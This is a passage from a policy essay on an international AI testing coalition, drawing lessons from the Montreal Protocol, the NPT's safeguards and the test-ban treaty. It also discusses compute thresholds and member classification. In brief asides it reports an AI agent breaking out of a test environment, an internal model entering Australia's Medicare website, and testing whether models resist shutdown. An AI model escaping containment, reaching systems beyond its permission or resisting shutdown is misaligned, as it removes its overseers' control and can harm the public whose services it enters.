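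Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location in 2019, also in *Nature*. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind brings air from the Asian mainland. They combined sudden peaks in CFC-11 with weather models to work out where the air had picked up the gas. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no suitable stations nearby.

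Several Chinese foam manufacturers had meanwhile admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Chinese government inspected foam factories across the country, closed illegal production sites and increased its monitoring. In 2021 two further studies found that emissions from eastern China had dropped, and that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to around their earlier level.

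China had reported that it ended CFC production with support from the fund, and its yearly reports did not show the illegal factories. Scientists in other countries detected the excess emissions about five years after they began, and most of these emissions stopped within two years of the scientists' first paper. The parties did not declare China in breach of the protocol. Public evidence and China's willingness to act seem to have mattered more than the formal procedure.

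The parties have tried to make similar breaches easier to find. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* records that in 2019 the chair of the Multilateral Fund's executive committee reported to them on monitoring, verification, and enforceable licences and quotas, with reference to CFC-11. In July 2026 the committee approved pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring that will cost $9.25 million, according to the fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*.

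But in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on how countries would host new stations. They also discussed emissions of HFC-23, another strong greenhouse gas, which are higher when estimated from atmospheric measurements than in countries' reports. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

Hidden breaches would be harder to detect in an AI coalition than under the Montreal Protocol, because other countries can measure the gas from a factory that uses CFC-11, but a skipped safety test produces no emissions. The coalition would depend more on inspections and whistleblowers, and on prompt notice from developers, which Australia did not get in the Medicare case.

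### A common end point for testing capacity

The protocol's combination of funding and fixed deadlines suits a deployer state such as Kenya. A coalition could require every member to reach the same basic standard within five years. Each would have to keep a staffed contact point for AI incidents, be able to check another country's test certificate, and test released models in its own languages and public services. Richer members could meet the standard on entry. Kenya could set up the contact point in its first year and receive funding for the other requirements as it met each deadline.

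Paying only incremental costs, as the fund does, would help limit the bill. A coalition might pay for evaluators and secure computers, for example, but not for a national data centre that Kenya wanted for other reasons. Setting the price would be harder than it is for refrigerators, because testing has no equivalent of a kilogram of HFCs avoided. One test can take an afternoon or several months, and an institute can complete many easy tests without learning much. Donors would need to pay for particular skills and check them, perhaps through the joint exercises that testing institutes already hold.

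A five-year delay in these tasks would do little harm if other members tested the models Kenyans used. The same delay would be dangerous for a state that trains frontier models, because tests in other countries would not cover the models its developers were building.

AI also develops much faster than refrigerators are replaced. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. If that gap held and China had a ten-year delay before testing was required, its developers would match today's American models in the first year and could release untested models for the remaining nine years.

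Host states could cause a similar problem. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build and a planned gigawatt-scale site that should take twelve. If a coalition gave a host state ten years to start keeping untested models out of its data centres, a developer could build one there and run untested models for almost the whole exemption. Even the one-year delay for host states in the hypothetical terms described earlier could be too long, unless the developer's home state already required the tests.

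Article 5's consumption limit would be more useful to an AI coalition than its ten-year delay. The delay let developing countries postpone their cuts, while the limit stopped them from becoming large consumers in that time. A coalition could likewise give a member extra time to train officials and pass procurement laws, provided that nobody in the country trained or hosted an untested frontier model before the extension ended. This limit would have to apply to each model, regardless of the country's population, because a per-person limit like the one that let populous countries use more CFCs would let them train more powerful models without testing.

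A poor country with a new frontier developer might object that it could not afford the tests. The coalition could pay for the tests or send evaluators from another member instead of waiting for the country to build its own institute, which would cost far more. The coalition could then require the tests starting with the developer's first frontier model.

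## What does the nuclear treaty's division between armed and unarmed states show?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) treats its members more unequally than the Montreal Protocol does, and it sets no end date for the inequality. Five members have nuclear weapons, and all the others have promised never to acquire them. The treaty took effect in 1970, and nearly every state has joined it.

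The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its inspectors mainly to states without nuclear weapons, but tests of frontier models would have to start in the states that already have the technology. A coalition that copied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would therefore exempt the United States and China, where most of the risk arises. The nuclear system's rule for states with very little nuclear material suits AI much better. Those states face lighter checks until their nuclear activity passes a limit.

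### The bargain, article by article

Six of the eleven articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy of the text kept by the UN's disarmament office, contain the main bargain:

- Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them.
- Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive or make the weapons, or to seek help in making them.
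- Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- Article IV gives all parties a right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks those with the means to help the others develop it.
- Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.
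- Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the UK, France and China meet that definition. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only as an unarmed state unless the parties amended the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including each of the five armed states, so any of those five could block the admission of a sixth armed state.

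The treaty's fixed date made sense for weapons, because admitting each new state to the armed group once it had tested a bomb would have rewarded the test. In an AI coalition, a fixed date would let a state that acquired its first frontier developer later keep its lighter testing duties just when it had a model to test.

Article III also bars every party, armed or unarmed, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. The rule doesn't apply to sales between armed states.

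### Whom the inspectors visit

An unarmed member signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Plant operators keep records, the government reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors weigh items, take samples and install seals and cameras. For each plant they then work out whether anything is missing:

- material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

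If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find only 104 kg, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a 1 kg gap every year would add up to about one bomb's worth in eight years.

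This arithmetic works only for material that the inspectors know about. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement while it ran a secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. According to an IAEA account reproduced by Iran Watch, this discovery and later events in North Korea led the agency to look for undeclared activities as well. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. States can choose whether to accept it.

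The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect that choice. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the results for 2025, counts 182 states with comprehensive agreements, of which 138 also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For the other 63, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

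The five armed members have voluntary offer agreements, under which each state lists civilian facilities and the IAEA picks some to inspect. The United States and the UK first made such offers in 1967, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their competitors. The American offer covers every nuclear facility except those of direct national security significance, but the IAEA selects very few of the sites available to it. In 2024 the IAEA made field checks at more than 1,300 facilities worldwide but applied safeguards at ten selected facilities in the five armed states, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The agreements also let these states withdraw material from safeguards, as El Balad notes.

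India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) describes their safeguards agreements as item-specific, which means inspectors check only the facilities and material each agreement names. All three can therefore run weapons programmes at other sites without breaching those agreements.

### Lighter checks for states with little to check

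Most unarmed members have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material. Since the 1970s they have been able to suspend most of the detailed procedures in their safeguards agreements by adding a small quantities protocol. According to an IAEA guide, over 100 states have done so. The protocol is meant to spare them work without weakening the system as a whole.

A state qualifies only while its holdings stay below set limits. It may have up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, for example, but only one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Enriched uranium contains a raised share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the agreement counts it by how useful that share makes it for a bomb:

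- at 20 per cent enrichment or more, counted weight = weight × enrichment;
- below 20 per cent, counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment².

Two kilograms of uranium enriched to 40 per cent count as 0.8 kg (2 × 0.4). A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent also count as 0.8 kg (100 × 5 × 0.04²). The state could keep its protocol if it held either amount, but not if it held both.

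The IAEA explains that the original protocol let a state hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them. The agency had also given up its normal right to inspect, so it had to take a state's word that its holdings were below the limits. In June 2005, when 76 states had a protocol in force, the IAEA's board of 35 governments agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system.

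The board kept the protocol but changed its terms that September. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the new version, under which a state must:

- give the agency an initial report on its nuclear material;
- allow inspections;
- notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility or authorises someone else to do so.

That decision also ends the lighter checks, even if the state has no nuclear material yet. Under the old text, they continued until material entered a facility. The board had approved Saudi Arabia's protocol, for example, on the old terms three months before the change. By September 2023, the country had almost finished its first research reactor with the protocol still in force. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) explains that the exemptions would lapse only when nuclear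 material entered the reactor. The Saudi government gave up the protocol in 2024, which UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) attributes to the country's plans for more nuclear energy.

The board could not rewrite protocols that states had already signed, so the IAEA had to ask each government to accept the new text. Sierra Leone switched only in 2024. The IAEA counted 86 states on the revised text in June 2025, and El Balad reports that eleven were still on the old one at the end of that year. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about states on the old text. More than twenty years after the change, the EU expressed concern about this in a statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS. An AI coalition could avoid the same delay if its entry terms made later revisions binding on every member.

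### How well the treaty has worked

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Five are the treaty's armed members, and the others are India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as unarmed states.

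The NPT is only part of the reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. American promises of protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own, and many other countries lacked the money or the motive. But a government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, and IAEA inspections provide some of that assurance.

A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. He recommends four months' notice for an agreement limiting AI, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

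The treaty has done less to make the armed states disarm. Article VI sets no deadline or number of weapons to remove, and nobody inspects progress. The unarmed states once had some leverage, because a majority of parties had to decide after 25 years whether the treaty would continue, but they lost it in 1995 when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The parties agreed on thirteen disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010, as The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) recounts, but the unarmed states could not compel the armed states to carry them out.

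The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 for January 2025, with 90 per cent of them held by the United States and Russia. The armed states can cite this decline in their defence, and most of it followed deals between those two countries. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in April 2026 that the number was rising for the first time in decades, which critics can cite against the armed states.

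Frustration with Article VI led 122 states to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It bans the weapons for every party on the same terms, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it binds only states without nuclear weapons. Something similar could happen in AI if Kenya, Norway and Singapore agreed strict and uniform testing terms without the United States or China. The terms would be fair among the members, but none of them could order a test of an unreleased frontier model.

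### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they need consensus to adopt a final document. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. Members last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The immediate obstacle to adopting the draft was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said other sections had also caused difficulties, and he never put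 the draft forward for adoption.

Observers disagree about how much of the deadlock Iran explains. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes it to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the armed states' resistance to serious talks about disarmament. The draft supports that view because, according to Geo News, negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START, which limited their arsenals until it expired in February.

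The NPT's obligations continue without a final document. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment calls the treaty "not broken, but bent" and blames growing discord among the armed states. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. An AI coalition that needed consensus to update its tests could also get stuck, and many generations of models would be released during sixteen years without an agreed update.

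Iran's complaint raises a further problem for inspections. Two nuclear-armed states attacked sites where Iran had accepted IAEA safeguards. Some AI strategists have proposed that rival powers deter each other by threatening to disable data centres. If governments took up that idea, a state hosting data centres might hesitate to give inspectors an accurate list of them.

### A literal copy for AI

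The table shows what the NPT's main terms would mean if a coalition applied them to frontier models, with the United States and China in the role of the armed states.

| NPT term | AI version | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed states may not transfer their weapons (I) | The United States and China keep their frontier models and guard the weights | Fewer models spread, but nobody has to test the originals |
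| Unarmed states may not acquire weapons (II) | No other state may develop a frontier model | Canada must hold Cohere below the threshold for good |
| Inspectors check unarmed states (III) | Inspectors visit data centres everywhere else | Host states reveal large training runs; the developers' home sites stay closed |
| Armed states offer some facilities voluntarily | The United States and China choose which models outsiders may test | The riskiest models can stay out of sight |
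| All parties negotiate on disarmament (VI) | All members negotiate on testing the models that the United States and China already have | No deadline and no penalty |

The situation in the fourth row is already close to reality. The American system of early access to models is voluntary, and British testers have learned how easily the US government can interrupt access for foreigners.

The NPT's unequal inspection rules suited its purpose, which was to stop more states from getting the bomb. Everyone already knew, without inspections, that the United States had nuclear weapons and that they were dangerous. But even a frontier developer may not know what its new model can do until someone tests it, and testing is needed first in the state with the most advanced developer.

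AI testing also requires different methods from nuclear inspection. A safeguards inspector compares the measured amount of nuclear material with the recorded amount. The same approach could establish how many chips a data centre has, but not whether a model resists shutdown or helps someone design a virus. AI testers cannot be sure that they have asked the right questions, whereas the amount of plutonium missing does not depend on who weighs it.

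An NPT-style coalition would still have some value to people who worry most about theft or dangerous models spreading to more countries. If the United States guarded its developers' weights and other states built no frontier models, fewer governments and criminals would have the most capable systems. But this would do nothing to prevent an accident at an American or Chinese company, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment.

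### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics it cites distrust the comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They also argue that private companies play a much larger part in AI, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about AI's risks, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

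Some of these differences count more than others against a testing condition. AI's many uses are a strong objection to a ban on acquiring it, which would deprive hospitals and schools of useful tools, but a weaker objection to requiring a few very large models to pass tests. The role of companies is a more serious obstacle, because a home state that accepts testing terms must then make firms comply, and they may resist in court or in the legislature.

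Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. She says it can supply concepts for describing rivalry between states, show which policies would fail for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The NPT's rule that only unarmed states must accept inspections is a good example of the second use, since a coalition can learn from it mainly what to avoid.

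The failure of the Baruch Plan supports the critics' political case. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before they share a view of what stability requires.

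That history suggests a further difficulty with testing. The superpowers promoted the NPT to stop the bomb from spreading, and most of its inspections fell on other countries. Under a testing condition, the United States and China would have to accept the most intrusive checks themselves. Finke argues that governments agreed to IAEA inspections because they considered the risk of nuclear war unacceptable, and he assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would see its risks similarly. But the governments that most need convincing to accept testing are those whose companies stand to lose from a delay.

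Trust matters even after governments agree. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz's review also covers, finds that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An American company that let Chinese testers examine an unreleased model would run the same kind of risk.

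Supporters of the comparison often want stronger controls than testing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt training runs above a set amount of computing. It cites the NPT and the IAEA as evidence that states can govern a dangerous technology by combining law, verification and institutions. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the draft by Scher and colleagues rest on similar reasoning. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will exists.

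Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, handles the central problem better than a copy of the NPT would. As Hatz describes it, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and limit what they supply to non-members. States with frontier developers would therefore have duties from the start. Critics of such plans warn that a group of advanced states could widen global inequality, a complaint people also make about the nuclear system.

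### Parts worth borrowing

The revised small quantities protocol offers the most useful model. Suppose Kenya joined a coalition with no frontier developer and no large data centre. It could file one initial report on its computing sites and any company training large models, followed by a short report each year, and agree to an occasional visit. It would keep these lighter terms until one of two things happened:

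- the government authorised a data centre above an agreed size;
- a company under its authority planned a training run above an agreed amount of computing.

Either would be enough, just as a state under the nuclear treaty loses its protocol if it exceeds the limits on material or decides to build a facility. The second trigger is necessary because a Kenyan company could train a model on rented chips in Norway without building anything at home. Both triggers apply at the planning stage because, as Saudi Arabia's reactor illustrates, if the lighter terms lasted until a model was finished, the coalition might learn of the model only when it was ready to use.

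The limits would need revising more often than those for uranium, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model almost every year, while a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could lower a computing limit when models need less computing to reach a given level of performance. A coalition would have to let such changes take effect without each member signing again, or it would repeat the IAEA's twenty-year wait.

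A coalition could also borrow the IAEA's distinction between "all material" and "declared material". It might be able to confirm that an American developer had tested every model it declared, yet not know whether the company was using others internally. The coalition should state in its published findings whether they cover all of a developer's models or only the declared ones. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare website was an internal model, so Australians would have learned nothing about it from a clean record for OpenAI's public products.

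To work for AI, the NPT's export rule would need one change. It would have to cover states with frontier developers as well as those without. The treaty puts conditions on supplies to unarmed states but not on trade among armed ones. If a coalition used the same wording for chips, Taiwan would have to check that Kenya met the testing terms before selling to it, but could supply American developers without checking whether anyone had tested their models.

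A coalition could also keep the renewal vote that NPT members gave up in 1995. If the differentiated terms expired after a few years unless a majority renewed them, deployer states could refuse to renew when home states had not carried out their tests. A failed vote could leave the coalition with no testing terms. To reduce that risk, the entry terms could keep the home states' duties in force until members agreed on a replacement.

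## How should a coalition decide which group a state is in, and when it moves?

An AI coalition that borrowed the nuclear system's lighter checks would need to set its own limits and get evidence of when a state had reached them. It would do best to attach duties to activities, such as planning a large training run, and group states by what their companies and data centres are doing. Any single measure of those activities would put some important states in the wrong group, so the rule has to combine several.

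### Where developers and data centres are

Most AI developers and most AI computing power are in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable models by country. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates where computing power has ended up since 2022, and an earlier Epoch AI dataset covers known clusters of AI chips.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
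|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

Few of the models in the first row are frontier models, because a model can count as notable for its historical importance or citations. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

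China's figures are the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

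Data centres are spreading to countries with no frontier developer. Of the 96 large sites in Epoch AI's database, the four that draw the most power are American, but the fifth is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, at 473 megawatts.

### Six possible criteria

A coalition could classify states by any of six facts about their companies, models or data centres. Each requires different evidence and leads to different mistakes.

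| Criterion | Evidence needed | States it would misclassify |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal seat | Company registers | A state where the staff work but the company is not registered |
| Place of training | Data centre and customer records | Malaysia, if a foreign company trains there; Canada, if Cohere trains abroad |
| Control of the weights | Contracts and access logs | Any state where someone has downloaded an open-weight model |
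| Training compute | The developer's own records | China, if its developers need less computing for the same result |
| Measured capability | Results of common tests | A state whose developer has not tested its best model |
| Installed computing power | Site visits, satellite images, customs records | Host states with no developer; states whose developers rent chips abroad |

A coalition would naturally start with a developer's legal seat, because a home state's power over a developer comes from its courts. But a company can change its registered office without moving any staff. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, although it builds on other companies' models and would not count as a frontier developer. If Mistral registered in Abu Dhabi and left its engineers in Paris, the United Arab Emirates would become the home state under this test,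 but France could still order the people who run the model to open it to testers.

A coalition should therefore also consider where a developer's managers and engineers work. Epoch AI's table of models lists Google DeepMind as American, but it would then have two home states, the UK and the United States, which would need to agree on who carried out each test.

The place of training is better for identifying states that host supercomputers than states that have frontier developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available remotely. Chip ownership is no better a guide, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

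The Emirates shows why a state can be hard to classify. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government-backed investment in national AI projects. More than three-fifths of the projects it tracks worldwide disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A data centre that a government calls its own may therefore run American models. The Emirates also has local models, including the Falcon series from a state-funded institute, but Schwab and colleagues count it among the states without a frontier developer. It would be a host state now, and would also become a home state if a local laboratory used the chips in the country's data centres for a large enough training run.

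Whoever controls a model's weights can retrain it, withdraw it or hand it to testers. Control of the weights stops being a useful way to classify states once a developer publishes them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Only China could have ordered a test of that model before its release, even though anyone in Kenya can now control a copy.

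Installed computing power has a similar weakness, since Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. A country with many chips may be using them for other purposes, such as recommending videos. The total is still a useful warning, because it shows where a large training run could happen.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what a coalition cares about, but somebody has to test the model first. A state whose developer had tested nothing would stay in the group with lighter testing terms. The coalition would also have to set the threshold at either a fixed score or a distance from the best model. More states would reach a fixed score every year. If the threshold rose with the best model, a state could leave the group with heavier terms while its developer's model was as dangerous as before.

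### The thresholds in European and American law

The EU uses training compute as a first test and allows for exceptions. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists evidence for such a decision, including test results, autonomy and access to tools. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

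California's S.B. 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue test of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. CSIS reports that New York adopted the same combination in the final version of its RAISE Act. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a government laboratory that sells nothing.

The compute threshold a coalition chooses changes which countries count as home states. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all American. On those public estimates, that threshold would group China with Kenya as a state without a frontier developer. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would make China a home state if Epoch's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is right. France might count too, because outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, from 2024, above the EU's threshold.

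A much lower threshold would bring in many more countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* covers models above 10²³ operations, the level at which the EU's basic duties begin, and lists countries including Finland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine.

Any fixed number becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and two of its entries show how far this has gone:

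- Grok 4, released in July 2025: about 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations, score 147.4;
- Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026: about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, score 148.2.

Grok 4 used about 86 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5 for nearly the same score. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the gap would still be wide if it were off by a factor of a few. Kimi K2.5 falls below both the European and the Californian computing thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom was concerned about this kind of model when he vetoed California's S.B. 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

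Faster hardware also makes numbers outdated by making large runs easier to complete. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2.6 days if a single run could use the whole site at the speed per H100 assumed earlier.

Outsiders also know less about recent training runs. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unless the entry terms let inspectors see the records, members would have to trust the figure from a developer's home state.

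Michigan's H.B. 4668, which has not passed, uses spending instead. It would cover only developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous year. This could include a cheap model that came out of a large research programme, as CSIS thinks DeepSeek-R1 did. But prices change too, and a state-owned data centre could charge a national company almost nothing for computing.

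The Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A coalition would need the same power, and a capability test for models like Kimi K2.5.

### Why a list of states is risky

With a named list, every government knows at once what its obligations are. But the list can become outdated, as the climate convention's annexes did. It can also do more serious damage by keeping a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on its list ratify it, and several have not.

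The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, so that the treaty could not take effect without the countries best able to build a bomb.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although nearly 180 states have ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. During the talks, India had objected to a clause that would keep the treaty from taking effect for any other state without India's consent.

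The list also no longer matches the countries with nuclear technology. It includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of a research reactor, but omits the United Arab Emirates, which has since built four power reactors. The parties can amend the treaty only after it takes effect, so they cannot amend the list to remove the states that are delaying the treaty.

An AI coalition could avoid the veto by letting its agreement take effect without any particular member. Its list would still become outdated, and states would lobby over their places on it. In January 2025 the US government published an export rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips and put Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the second tier. Harithas (2025) expected second-tier countries to try to move into the first, and warned that they might instead move closer to China or form their own bloc. The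 Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main limits applied.

A numerical threshold gives governments less to bargain over, but a developer can stop just short of it. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, for example, a company might plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ and do more of its work with techniques that the count leaves out.

Under an activity trigger, a duty begins when someone does a particular thing. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the EU's duties start when a provider places a model on the market, wherever the provider is established. The same rule applies to a company in California or Toronto, and no government has to admit that it belongs to a group. But this trigger comes too late for models that developers use internally before placing them on the market.

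The Act also has an earlier trigger. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Early notice is practical because developers have to plan large runs and allocate computing for them in advance. A coalition could start its testing duties then, before the model exists.

### How quickly a state can change groups

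Finke based his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside an agreement buys enough chips for the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre for them. The current construction record is about four months, and he acknowledges that it could be beaten. Most sites take longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest ones go from empty land to operation in less than two years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

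Models can spread about as quickly as the fastest data centre is built. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The delay depends on the skill, and in October Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyberattacks. A company in a country with no developer could download an open-weight model and build on it. That would not make its country a home state straight away, but it would shorten the time needed to become one.

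A coalition that sorted its members once a year could therefore have a state in the wrong group for most of that year. The planning-stage triggers suggested earlier for Kenya would avoid that delay.

### A rule with a graduation clause

A coalition could write the following rule into its entry terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Every member makes companies under its authority run the coalition's common tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The company does this before its staff start using the model.
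2. A member takes on home-state duties on the day a company under its authority reserves computing for a run above 10²⁵ operations, or on the day one of its models scores 150 or more on the common tests.
3. A member takes on host-state duties on the day it approves a site, or an operator accepts a contract, that gives one customer the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. A customer's chips in different member states count together.
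4. A company is under a member's authority if it has its registered office, its senior managers or most of its development staff there. If it moves, the old home state keeps its duties until another member takes them over.
5. Duties end after twelve months in which a state has met none of the conditions for them. A state can dispute its group, but it must carry out the duties in the meantime.
6. A panel of experts reviews the numbers every six months. Its changes bind all members after 60 days unless two-thirds of them object.

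The common tests in the first clause would be a short, mostly automated screen. The home state's duties would include the full tests, with outside evaluators and safeguards switched off. A score of 150 on Epoch's index corresponds to GPT-5, but a real coalition would want separate thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a specialised model could be dangerous despite a low average score.

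The third clause's limit of 10,000 chips is roughly the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. The limit would become outdated quickly, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. The panel would have to decide regularly whether 10,000 chips was still an unusual number.

### Four invented states

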